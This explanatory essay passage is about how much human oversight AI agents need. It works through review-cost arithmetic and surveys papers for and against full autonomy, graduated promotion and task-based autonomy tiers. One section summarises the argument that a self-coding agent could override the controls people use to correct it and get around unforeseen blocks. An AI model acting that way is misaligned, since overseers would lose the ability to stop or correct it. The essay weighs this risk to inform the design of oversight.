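Using one average harm for all actions is also wasteful. Suppose a review costs $4, β is 1.5, and the expected harm is $1 for a restart and $3 for an edit. If 85% of actions are restarts, the average harm is $1.30, and the formula gives a review rate of 31% for all actions. Applied to each kind separately, it gives a rate of 0% for restarts and 89% for edits, which is 13% of all actions. This lowers the expected cost per action from about $3.07 to $2.72.

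Delaying a repair for review can also cost money. If ten minutes of website trouble costs the retailer $200 in sales, a $4 review that delays the repair by ten minutes costs $204 in total. Reviewing the repair the next morning costs only $4, but may be too late to prevent any harm it causes.

For the loans, the main problem is deciding whose losses to count. A bank that counted only its own would put a very low cost on wrong rejections.

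### Whether AI should ever be fully autonomous

Some researchers would cap autonomy regardless of evidence or cost calculations. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Their best argument is that such an agent could override the controls people would use to correct its other mistakes. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which functions exist and can block some of them, such as contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way around these blocks that nobody foresaw.

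They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. It defines a fully autonomous AI as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The paper rejects any time limit on the ban because some of its arguments, such as the danger of an AI replacing its assigned goal with a harmful one, still apply as technology improves. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) is milder and calls full autonomy premature at this stage.

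One reply is that the argument depends heavily on these definitions. If "fully autonomous" already means "without responsible oversight", the definition itself implies that oversight is missing. The ban also doesn't settle most practical questions. The server-repair agent may work all night without a person, but it can't change its own limits, so neither definition covers it. The missile case supports comparing independent sources at least as much as it supports human approval, because a person who saw only the faulty display might have believed it. The argument is strongest against letting a system remove people's ability to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in that, and the useful automation described here doesn't need it.

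Others would extend autonomy as evidence accumulates. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time. Each promotion needs evidence and a person's authorisation, while demotion is automatic if quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes something similar for coding agents, which could lose a level of autonomy if a model upgrade makes their results worse. The best argument for this approach is that a fixed limit doesn't change as people learn more about the agent. If an agent has restarted services safely a thousand times, making engineers approve each restart keeps them from riskier work.

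Evidence builds up most slowly for the actions that matter most. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of edits cause serious harm, the retailer needs about 300 consecutive edits without serious harm. At six a month, that takes 50 months, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Tests in a copy of the system are faster, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that results from a test environment may not carry over to another. It adds that an agent's skill at analysing a problem isn't evidence that it can safely act on the analysis. Gradual promotion therefore suits frequent, reversible actions much better than rare, permanent ones.

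A third view is that the task matters more than the system. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which holds that no way of organising work is best in every situation. They would match oversight to how critical, reversible, subjective and easy to verify a task is. The two deployments of one model are a good argument for this view, and so is *HAIF* (2026), a framework that assigns autonomy tiers to tasks. A system with a mature record on a well-defined, easily verified task gets tier 4 if errors have minor consequences, but only tier 2 if they are serious. If a task is hard to verify, even a system with a mature record cannot go above tier 1.

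Developers' preferences vary by task too. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) analysed 1,535 responses about how much autonomy developers would accept. For work on software and infrastructure, the median answer was AI that works under their approval. Developers were more comfortable letting AI organise existing knowledge than letting it make decisions that affect people or strategy. These preferences may differ from what is safe.

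The oversight needed also depends on which system does the task. If the retailer replaces the 30-line script with the repair agent, the task is still to get a failed service running. But the agent may edit a setting instead of restarting the service, so it needs closer checks than the script did.
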